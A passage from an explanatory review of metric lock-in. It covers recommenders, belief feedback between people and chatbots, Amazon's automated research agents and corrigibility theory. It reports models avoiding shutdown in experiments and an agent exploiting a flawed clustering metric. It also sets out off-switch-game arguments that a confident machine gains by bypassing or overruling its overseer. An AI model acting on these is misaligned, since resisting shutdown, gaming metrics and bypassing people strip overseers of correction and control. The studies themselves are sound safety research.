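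The model includes only one round of routine feedback. If small movements add up from month to month, the estimate eventually passes the threshold without any campaign, so the system is slow rather than stuck. It is permanently stuck only if routine feedback carries no information, as with the piano video.

### Did the recommender correct itself?

Luo and colleagues could not observe the system's estimates of users' tastes, so they inferred the correction from what it recommended. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group's recommendations contained a 3.9% larger share of games than the control group's, a 2.5% larger share of anime and a 2.4% smaller share of videos about books. The categories that gained most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos had already been watching. Use of live broadcasts, which were not part of the short-video ranking, did not change.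 If the reminders had simply made people fonder of the app, they would probably have watched more live broadcasts too.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Celebrity entertainment itself made up about 2% of the videos shown, and that share rose by only 0.58% in relative terms. For a user shown 400 videos a day, that is roughly one extra celebrity video every three weeks, although this average includes the many users in the treatment group who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the system would adjust most for users who had already seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance.

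The celebrities may also have worked as advertising. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the main cause but can't fully rule it out. Or people may have stayed up out of curiosity, and the system then learned from their longer sessions. In that case the recommender would still have prolonged the effect, even if it had estimated everyone's interest in celebrities correctly.

Because the platform assigned users at random, there is little doubt that the campaign raised late-night use. It is plausible that the system corrected a mistake, but this has not been demonstrated. If it did, the recommender had only lacked examples and was not slow to learn. In the Vietnamese tests, by contrast, the models had lost plasticity and learned more slowly even when they saw the right text.

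The correction also did nothing for the campaign's goal of getting people to bed, because new data can correct a system's estimates under a metric but not the metric itself. The platform ranks videos by predicted behaviour, such as how long people watch. The new data made those predictions more accurate, so the system got better at keeping people up.

### Showing items at random

The campaign helped only because somebody happened to promote a kind of video the recommender had underrated. Randomised exposure avoids relying on such luck by showing a randomly chosen item in a small share of cases, so every item keeps producing some data.

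Suppose the site with three videos picks one at random 1% of the time. On average, the piano video overtakes the cooking video after about 117 more showings, which takes about 350 random showings, or 35,000 showings in total. Random showings get 7.7 clicks per hundred and the cooking video gets 9, so the site loses about five clicks over those 350 showings. Once the piano video is ahead, the site gets nearly three more clicks per hundred showings than before.

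Few random showings are needed here because there are only three videos and all users have the same tastes. The Chinese platform shows a typical user about 400 videos a day, which Luo and colleagues sort into 38 categories. If 1% of those videos were random, a user would see four a day, and it would take three years to show them 117 from every category. Platforms can shorten this by pooling data from users they assume have similar tastes, or by favouring the items they know least about. Either way, most of the videos shown to gather data don't suit the user, so the site's score falls before it rises. A platform that runs only a short trial could therefore reject random exposure before any benefit appears.

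Random exposure also helps if the site later replaces its metric. Suppose, for example, that the site switches from clicks to ratings that viewers give a day after seeing an item. It would already have shown some people the items that ranked low on clicks, and if it had also collected their ratings, it could start to apply the new metric at once.

This remedy works less well if the recommendations change what people like. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. After each click, the new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, their opinion just before the click and the content's position. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a user who starts at −1 and always clicks on content at +1 ends up at about 0.14, on the other side of the issue. Their clicks then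 reflect a taste that the system helped to create, and even showing content at random would measure that taste instead of the original one.

Users in this model can protect themselves by clicking less. Those who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion, though this is partly because the model assumes that opinions drift back when exposure ends. They also miss content they would have enjoyed, and a system that counts every ignored video as disliked will estimate their preferences incorrectly.

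### When people and an AI count each other's beliefs twice

A chatbot can form a similar loop with a whole population. People ask it questions and adopt some of its answers, and developers train the next version on what people write and prefer. Qiu and colleagues propose that this loop can entrench a false belief, because each side treats the other's opinion as independent evidence.

In their model, $N-1$ people and one AI estimate an unknown number, each taking repeated noisy measurements of it. The people don't talk to one another, but each exchanges estimates with the AI. When they combine estimates, they weight each by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance and measures its holder's confidence. The AI multiplies each person's stated precision by a trust factor $\lambda_1$, and each person multiplies the AI's by $\lambda_2$. A factor of 1 means trusting the other as much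 as oneself.

Suppose a woman tells the AI that the number is about 10. The AI includes this in its estimate and reports the result back to her. She takes the report as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although part of it is her own. At the next step, the AI learns from her increased confidence. If $p$ is the precision that comes from somebody's own measurements and $q$ their total precision, then

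$$q^{\text{person}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\,q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\,\lambda_1\,q^{\text{person}}_t .$$

Putting the second equation into the first shows that a person's old confidence returns after two steps, multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The threshold is therefore

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1 .$$

Below this threshold, the influence of earlier confidence fades and the group's estimate converges to the truth. Above it, that influence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only in proportion to time. New measurements soon have almost no effect, and the estimate stays close to where the early measurements put it. In numerical runs with the product at 0.9, estimates converged to the true value. At 1.0, they still tended towards it, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value.

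With $N = 101$, there are 100 people and lock-in occurs when $100\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$. If the two factors are equal, they only need to exceed 0.1, so lock-in occurs even if each side discounts the other's confidence almost tenfold. If both factors are 0.2, $100\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 4$, and five round trips multiply the old confidence by 1,024.

The condition looks easy to meet in this example because the AI adds up the discounted confidence of all 100 people. If it averaged their discounted confidence instead, giving each person a weight of 1/100, the product would equal $\lambda_2$, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically pass the threshold.

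"False" also has a weak meaning here. The theorem shows that the estimate will almost surely not settle on exactly the right number, but not how far off it will be. Since the early measurements come from 100 people, the final error may be only about a tenth of the typical error in one person's measurement. The more worrying result is that no amount of later evidence can reduce the error.

### Simulated opinions

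To see whether something similar happens with opinions in ordinary language, the researchers gave 100 simulated people statements from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had read all their views, and then revised their own. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, simulated both the people and the authority. On all four topics, opinions that had been spread out converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

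The double-counting model combines estimates by weighted averaging, so it predicts that a group whose opinions average 0.5 will freeze near 0.5. In the Ginsburg case, the group started at about 0.5 and finished near 0.9, so something else must have moved it. This may have been the language model's own leaning, which all 100 people and the authority shared. Such a leaning could produce agreement even without the feedback loop, so the simulation is poor evidence for the mechanism in the equations.

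### Evidence from real conversations

The WildChat dataset contains about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, recorded over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects near the root and specific ideas at the ends of the branches. They scored variety by how far up the tree two randomly chosen concepts meet, on average. Chess and taxation would meet only near the root, so they would score higher than two chess openings, which would meet almost at once. The main analysis covered concepts about morality, politics or religion in users' own messages.

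Variety in these messages fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers included concepts of every kind, variety fell for both models. They suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but this wouldn't easily explain the difference on moral and political subjects. They also suggest that users may learn more uses for a versatile tool over time, which would increase variety.

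They then looked at three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. If new versions learn from recent users and pass back what they learn, variety should start to fall faster at those dates. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three. On another measure, topic entropy, it seemed to turn upwards at one date, though this could be chance. Among the most active 1% of users, variety after updates was lower than the existing trend predicted in all six analyses, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

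This is suggestive evidence that updates reduced the variety of what people discussed. It is much weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having newer training data. It also isn't evidence of lock-in, because the logs show which topics people discussed but not how firmly they held their views. Someone who asks about fewer subjects may be as open to persuasion as before. Qiu and colleagues assume that falling variety is an early sign of lock-in, but the logs can't be used to test this. They call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run.

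### Lock-in without a metric

In the double-counting model, the people and the AI all try to find the right answer, but they get stuck because they mistake repetition for confirmation. Their opinions become uniform, and new evidence hardly changes them. These are the main symptoms of metric lock-in, but the case falls outside the definition because they don't result from optimising a fixed metric.

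Replacing the metric may end lock-in in a recommender that has optimised clicks, provided it has data on the items it used to ignore. In the belief model there is no metric to replace, and extra measurements don't help once the echo has grown large enough. The remedy has to weaken the loop itself, for instance by training the AI on evidence that doesn't come from its own users, or by having people give less weight to a chatbot's agreement when it may have learned the opinion from them.

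## Agents that take the metric as given, and a model of agents that do not

A search for better programs can get stuck on one approach even when the model doing the searching never changes. Research agents are language models that write code, run experiments and keep whatever raises a score, usually a fixed metric. Their weights stay the same, so if an agent stops trying alternatives, the cause can't be entropy collapse or lost plasticity during the search.

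### Amazon's twelve-week trial

In AutoResearch, a 630-line script by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, a language model repeatedly edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the edit if the result scores better on held-out data. Karpathy used it for experiments that took five minutes on one processor. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that their team at Amazon applied the same loop to two parts of its book recommendations, running more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks.

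The first system places books in a mathematical space so that a customer's likely next purchase lies close to a book they have already bought. Its metric, Recall@6, measures how often the actual next purchase is among a book's six nearest neighbours. Engineers reached 3.79% after four weeks of manual work. The agents averaged 6.18% across 11 test dates, 1.63 times the engineers' figure, and reached 6.90% on the best date. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors.

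The second system sorts books into clusters within clusters, like folders on a computer. Its metric, weighted coherence, is

$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3,$$

where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the average similarity of books that share a cluster at the first, second and third levels. Random assignment scores 0.26, and the team's hand-tuned version scored 0.348. The agent's best version scored 0.735. These experiments took less than an hour each, so the team ran more than 150 of them.

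The agent made one improvement that the metric did not measure. The first system could place only about 17% of the books, because the rest had no purchases linking them to others. The agent noticed this gap while testing something else and wrote a fallback that placed the remaining books by their text. Nobody had set this as a goal, but the agent's instructions included statistics about the data. Chandran and colleagues think that without those statistics the agent would have kept improving results for the 17%.

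The team measured all of this on past data. It had not yet tested whether either score predicts what customers do, although trials with real customers had begun.

### Runs of near-identical attempts

Both searches stalled repeatedly. In one run, the clustering agent adjusted an earlier design in five consecutive experiments, and the score changed by no more than 0.008. It also tried four values of a single setting and got results within 0.01 of each other. In another run, it ran ten consecutive experiments on one extra training signal that made almost no difference. The agent also tested training for 100 epochs at least six times, although it had been told that this had failed and not to try it again.

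For the first system, the team added a separate agent, the critic, which acts only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over the last five experiments. From a score of 5.48%, for example, the search would have to reach 5.92% within five experiments to avoid triggering it. The critic then reads the history and writes two to five sentences that point the search towards a different kind of solution. The instruction lapses as soon as the search finds an improvement worth keeping. When the team tried a window of three experiments, the critic reacted to noise, and with eight it reacted after the search had wasted a lot of computing.

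The critic's most useful instruction came after several experiments that had combined the same compressed data in different ways. It wrote that the problem was the model's input data, not the model itself, and that the agent should describe each book by the books bought alongside it. Within three experiments, Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98%, and later work built on this approach to reach 6.90%. The table shows the best score under each arrangement.

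| Arrangement | Best Recall@6 |
|---|---|
| Engineers working by hand | 3.79% |
| One agent, changing settings and design only | 3.73% |
| One agent, rewriting the whole program | 4.17% |
| With a second agent that repairs code before it runs | 5.48% |
| With the critic as well | 6.90% |

The team introduced these arrangements one after another, so the later ones also benefited from earlier findings. The jump after the critic's instruction is better evidence of its effect than the table, though it is a single case.

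The search had lost variety, but a few sentences restored it, which counts against calling this metric lock-in. As in the three-option model, the correction worked quickly because it described the neglected option, so the agent did not have to find it by chance. The repeated 100-epoch tests look more like a failure to respond to correction. Chandran and colleagues attribute them to the agent's limited memory and its tendency to decide that the circumstances were different this time, neither of which comes from the metric.

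Keeping only the best version also contributes to stalling. *GEAR* (2026) keeps a population of versions instead, so that a partly successful idea can survive long enough to be combined with others. With the same computing budget, all three variants of this method beat AutoResearch and were still finding improvements after it had settled on one solution. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains a critic on the results of past experiments to predict whether a proposed change will help. This critic judges each proposal in advance, whereas Amazon's was used only after a stall. Both critics depend on the existing score, so they can improve a search for higher scores but can't reveal that the score is wrong.

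### A better score for worse clusters

The clustering score turned out to be wrong. The agent found it could raise coherence by allowing the system more codes, which split the books into finer clusters. Two editions of the same cookbook make a very coherent cluster, but a customer who opens that cluster finds nothing new. At the deeper levels, many clusters shrank to a single book. This is ordinary proxy failure, and people noticed it because they looked at the clusters as well as the score.

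The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the clusters were. It now had targets for coherence, genre purity and median cluster size. None of the 15 runs met all three. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the targets is inherent in the problem and that tuning would not remove it. A person then designed a separate processing step outside the model.

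The conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. The agent could see the additional measures but still optimised a single target, and its searches tended to stall near whatever had worked before. More than 150 failures from such a search show that meeting all three targets together is hard, not that it is impossible.

### A test that the agents could not rewrite

In both systems, the agents could read the evaluator's results but could not change its code, because an agent that keeps whatever raises its score might otherwise keep an edit to that code. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes another automated research loop with the same separation between the agents and the measurement.

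Chandran and colleagues write that the locked evaluator prevents an agent from gaming the metric. Their clustering results contradict this. Locking the code prevents tampering, but an agent can still exploit flaws in what the code measures, and people have to find every such flaw. The team reported several measures instead of one, explained in the instructions why each mattered, and had people inspect the results between runs. These steps reduced the problem, but the agent always took the metric as given. The team considers this the most fundamental open problem.

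An agent can report a faulty test without having the power to change it, so the tension is smaller than it first appears. Amazon could have kept the evaluator locked and let the agent stop to ask whether clusters containing a single book were wanted. But stopping takes time, and the score was still rising. Whether a machine has a reason to ask in such a case depends on how sure it is about its goal.

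### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a machine that works for a person but doesn't know exactly what she wants. It is considering an action whose value to her is $U$, and it has three choices:

- It can act without asking, which has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[U]$.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
- It can propose the action and let her decide. If she knows $U$, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the machine off when it is negative. She therefore receives $\max(U, 0)$, and the expected value is $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$.

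The value of asking is the difference between the third choice and the better of the first two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

This can never be negative. $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ or 0, so its average is never less than $\mathbb{E}[U]$ or 0. If the machine assigns some probability to $U$ being positive and some to $U$ being negative, the average is strictly larger than both $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0, and asking is the best choice.

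Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields $6 - 8 = -2$ on average, and switching off yields 0. If the machine asks, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking yields $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average.

A machine that is certain of +10 expects 10 whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by asking. Switching off is always worth 0, so if the person makes the wrong decision one time in five, the machine expects 8 from asking and 10 from acting, which gives it a reason to bypass her. The table shows how the comparison changes as the machine becomes more confident.

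| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Asking a person who never errs | Asking a person who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the person is fallible, asking her is no longer worthwhile once the machine's confidence exceeds about 89%. Even if she is a perfect judge, the gain from asking falls from 6 in the first row to 0.2 in the third, where a small penalty for interrupting her would stop the machine from asking.

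A machine that treats its metric as the goal is always in the last row. Amazon's loop did not represent the possibility that the team wanted something other than coherence. In this model, the agent had no reason to stop when the clusters shrank to one book, because it could not have learned anything about its goal from a person's objection.

The person's decision helps only because it depends on $U$. If she approved at random with probability $q$, asking would be worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never better than both acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this precise for a machine whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The value of asking is then

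$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she approves, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is unsure and her approval rises steeply with the action's value. The second is the price of being overruled for no reason.

Designers should not simply make machines very unsure about their goals, because a machine that knows little about what people want makes poor proposals. Its results get worse once its uncertainty exceeds what the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from. They therefore recommend matching a machine's uncertainty to the real uncertainty about its goal.

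### Obedience to people who make mistakes

If people are fallible, a machine that always obeys them can do no better than they do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a series of orders that are usually, but not always, in her interest. One robot follows every order. Another uses the orders to estimate what she values, then does what seems best for her. The paper proves that the ideal version of the second robot, if its model of her is right, does at least as well as the obedient one on every order, and better overall if she sometimes makes mistakes.

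That advantage comes entirely from disobedience. In the simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed an order only when the order was the best one available. This behaviour is desirable in a self-driving car carrying a toddler, who might give bad orders, but it relies on a correct model of the person.

A machine's model of a person's preferences may leave out something the person cares about. Suppose a machine sorts books and has learned that people value similarity and purity of genre, but it can't represent the size of a cluster. When someone rejects a set of one-book clusters, the machine can't find a preference that explains the rejection, so it treats the rejection as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant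 extra features erred towards obedience and still did well in the end.

They propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first few orders without question and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot goes on obeying. In simulations with ten such orders, this improved the results of robots whose models were missing features, without harming those whose models had the right ones. For now, they advise building machines that err on the side of obedience, since the machines' models of people will certainly be wrong somewhere.

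An assistant can stop deferring to its user if it expects even a small share of the user's answers to be misleading. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant considering a hotel booking whose value to its user could be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the assistant thinks more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, it does better to book without asking.

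Neth also separates asking from deferring, since a machine may ask for an answer and then overrule it. In the second row of the table, a refusal from someone who errs one time in five lowers the machine's confidence in the action from 90% to 69%. The action is still worth about +0.8 on average, so a machine that is free to choose after the refusal goes ahead. This is arguably sensible when the machine's original confidence was justified, but the off-switch was meant to protect people from unjustified confidence.

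Deference can fail even if the person always reasons well, because the machine may know something she does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code that deletes files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

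| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version installed | +3 | −5 |
| New version installed | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only when she has the new version, and the outcome is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user for her own benefit. If it could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial communication can make a machine defer less than no communication.

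### Mistakes in the machine's beliefs

The theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about $U$ are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programming error makes them wrong. CIRL is the wider theory of machines that learn what people want by cooperating with them. In the example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has. In one machine out of ten, somebody has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the outcome worth −50 appears to be worth +54.

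The faulty machine is still uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but it prefers that action in either case, so nothing the person says can change its choice. In 5% of all cases this produces the loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases yield at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

Adding an instruction to shut down doesn't help if the machine decides whether to follow it. If the code forces the machine to obey, the person can request the safe action and stop any machine that does something else, which raises the average to 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid situations in which the instruction works if it can, and the loss returns. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes working machines shut down too.

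Carey also doubts the safeguard of checking early orders. A machine might represent two different actions, such as stopping and continuing, as the same one. It would then appear to predict every order perfectly, pass the check, and ignore later orders to stop. He proposes instead a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, but he leaves open how to ensure this.

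These examples break the theorem's assumptions, so they don't refute it. But they give reason to doubt that uncertainty alone will keep a machine correctable, because the uncertainty has to allow for the possibility of the particular mistake that somebody needs to correct.

### When the machine has learned all it can

A further objection is that the machine may lose its reason to ask as it learns more over time. In the first row of the earlier table, asking was worth 6 because the machine didn't know whether the action was good. Suppose it could find out by reading the person's old messages instead. It would then act only when the action was good, and would also expect 6, without giving her a chance to stop it. If she errs one time in five, it would prefer reading the messages, since asking her is worth only 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that in their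 model the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about its goal.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, develops this into a general argument. Once a machine has learned everything it can about what people want, it can learn nothing more from their decisions, so it has no reason to defer to them. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

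This would be harmless if the machine had learned the right goal. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, a machine has the goal of filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask, but once it has an answer, it makes the paperclips.

The post quotes a reply from Stuart Russell, who co-created the off-switch game. He argues that a machine could become certain of such a goal only if its designers had ruled out from the start what people really want. A machine with broader beliefs would act cautiously and ask permission. If its goal ended up very slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

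Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of this approach, answers that a machine will stop asking once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He also thinks that any learning rule people can currently write down would settle on a goal far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that people can't correct.

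The objection therefore depends on the same weakness as Carey's. Little is lost when the machine stops deferring if its beliefs allow for the truth and the evidence can reveal it. But if its beliefs rule out the truth, more evidence makes it surer of a wrong answer, and correction stops having any effect. That loss of responsiveness would come from learning, not from a narrowed range of behaviour. The original game covers only one decision, so it can't show which outcome is more likely.

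### Which premises fit systems trained today

The premises behind the objections describe current systems well. People make mistakes, and they often approve of answers because the answers flatter them. Asking questions takes time, especially if an agent runs overnight. An agent may have read thousands of lines of code that its user has not. A language model has also learned a great deal about human preferences from its training text, so the user is not its only source of information about them.

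The main premise of the game fits much less well, because it requires a machine that holds explicit probabilities about what a person wants and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about training, which reinforces whatever scores well and has no natural place to insert doubt about the score. Russell replied that this applies only to systems built on deep learning and that future ones might combine it with more programmable methods, though the leading systems are still built on deep learning.

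Language models sometimes ask users questions, but how often depends heavily on the model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since replaced all three. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that on complex tasks its coding agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These findings don't measure whether the models asked when a question was worth interrupting the user.

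Language models' willingness to be switched off also seems to depend more on instructions than on doubt about their goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved no serious harm and only one kind of task, so it provides little evidence about dangerous situations.

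Developers can also train deference directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's proposal to reward a model for deferring and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, in the hope that deferring becomes a stable habit. A model with this habit would not need to calculate the value of asking. But the reward for deference would itself be a proxy, and the model could learn to defer only in situations the training covers.

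*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) is closer to the off-switch game. It scores a question by how far the answer shifts the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal, which requires knowing that goal. This works for a missing detail, such as the date of a flight, but it can't train a model to ask whether the goal its developers wrote down is the right one.

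## What the cases share and how lock-in is detected

The cases differ in what somebody optimised and in what went wrong, and few of the studies measured both variety and responsiveness.

| Case | What was optimised | Variety lost | Responsiveness measured? | Likely cause | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | Adaptivity index, through copied plans | All variety within a plan | No | Training plans that repeated one option | Not tried; removing the added weights would do it |
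| Models trained on checkable answers | Share of right answers | Often most token entropy, and some strategies | Yes, on a second task | Missing samples or slow weights | No, but entropy control often prevented it |
| Models trained on eight languages | Prediction loss | Not measured | Yes, with a repeated probe | Slow weights | No |
| Olmo 3 chatbots | Imitation, preferences, then checkable rewards | About two-thirds of variety in meaning | No | Narrow examples, then preference tuning | Partly, with broader examples |
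| GPT-4o update | Several rewards, including user ratings | Not published | Not in the model | Changed rewards and a discounted warning | Yes, with an earlier copy |
| Short-video recommender | Predicted behaviour, such as viewing time | Probably some kinds of video | Indirectly | Missing samples | Apparently, after a campaign |
| Amazon's research agents | Recall or coherence | Kinds of experiment | Informally | Keeping only the best version, and poor memory | Yes, with a critic's instruction |
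| People and an AI sharing beliefs (a model) | No metric | Range of opinions | Yes, in the equations | Self-produced data | No, above the threshold |

Only the models trained on checkable answers provide evidence of losing both variety and responsiveness to correction. Where a loss was reversed, the remedy came from outside the optimisation: a stored copy, examples from other models, a publicity campaign, or a second agent that read the search history.

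### Four causes of a slow response

Changing only the reward and waiting does not distinguish a system that rarely samples the better option from one whose weights update slowly. Supplying examples of the better option does, because it fixes the shortage of samples without making the weights update faster.

Self-produced data can hold back a system that has plenty of samples and learns quickly from them. *Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) describes a language model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own output. Sampling that output at temperature $T$ raises the odds between two answers to the power $1/T$ each round. At a temperature of 0.8, a 60:40 split becomes 78:22 after five rounds and 98:2 after ten, although nobody has scored either answer. The calculation assumes very large samples. With small ones, chance can also remove rare answers. Collecting more of the model's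 output doesn't help in either case, so the correction has to come from other data.

Sometimes the evidence is available and the system could change, but the people in charge give the evidence too little weight, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. They may have an incentive to do so. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models people who use AI at work and gradually lose the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The users adopt more AI than would be best for society because they get the extra output now, while part of the later loss falls on others.

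A long quiet period can have the same effect. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (Bouchaud, 2026), a physicist's review of economic instability, describes companies that hold spare stock against shortages. Just above the critical level of stock, crises are still extremely rare, so companies are tempted to cut further. Better measurement does not solve this problem unless somebody has to act on the result.

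### Measures of variety

The simplest test is to sample a system's outputs and calculate the effective number of options, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in nats (or $2^H$ if the entropy is in bits). Ten equally likely options have an effective number of 10. If one has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the effective number is 1.65, although all ten still occur.

This formula treats every pair of options as equally different. The Vendi Score, which Karouzos and colleagues used for Olmo 3, takes similarity into account. It puts the similarities between outputs in a matrix, divides the matrix by the number of outputs, and calculates $e^H$ from the resulting eigenvalues. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, so the pair counts as 1.22 outputs. On average, 16 answers from the Olmo base model counted as about 3.4, and 16 from the final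 chatbots counted as about 1.8.

These measures detect narrowing but not a loss of responsiveness. They also miss rare options. An option with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 answers, so a small sample can't distinguish a model that still produces it occasionally from one that almost never does. That difference largely determines how quickly a new reward can take effect.

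A rise in variety can also be misleading. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model answer school mathematics problems without reasoning first, its score for contradictions between answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Its accuracy fell, and they attribute the rise to a wider range of wrong answers. Sampling settings also affect the result. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, but the base model's developers recommend 1.0, so their results probably understate how varied that model is in normal use.

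### A deliberate change of target

The direct test of responsiveness is to change the target and measure how long the system takes to respond. With software, developers can run the test on a copy and then delete the copy, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese. Their test was expensive, adding an eighth to the cost of training. They also reset the optimiser before every task, because outdated gradients stored in it could have slowed learning even if the weights had not.

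Nobody can copy a person or a company, so Battu proposes a *path experiment*. Researchers would randomly assign teams to reach the same final level of AI assistance by different routes, for instance after a short or a long period of heavy use. They would then give every team the same unfamiliar problem. A difference in performance between the routes would show that the history of use, and not only the current level of assistance, had affected the teams' ability to adapt.

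Changing the target does not show why a response is slow unless the tester also tries supplying examples. The test also covers only the targets somebody thought to try.

The result can look too good if the system was previously trained on the new target. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tested this with speech models that learned German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. When later retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in fewer steps than models that had never learned it. Replacing the relearning models' earliest layers removed the advantage, so those layers had kept traces of German. A developer who tests a narrowed model on a skill it once had could therefore mistake relearning for a general ability to change.

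### Independent judgement

People can also judge outputs without knowing the score. They can notice qualities that the metric omits, such as the AI tutor's monotony, without having to define them in advance. But judges who see one output at a time miss repetition across outputs, and judging outputs also doesn't show how the system would respond to training.

Judgements are also uninformative when everything looks good. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz measured the educators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was about 0 for the first set of plans, nearly all of which got high ratings, and rose to 0.27 in the second round, when only 52% of ratings were a 4 or a 5. Someone who saw only the first result might have dismissed the educators as unreliable. The researchers recommend including some deliberately poor outputs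 to check whether the judges can tell good from bad.

They also recommend publishing the output that would get a perfect score, which takes little effort and needs no training run. A plan with five identical activities would have exposed the problem with their index immediately, and a page of one-book clusters would have done the same for Amazon's coherence score. The method is less useful when nobody can work out what the best-scoring output looks like.

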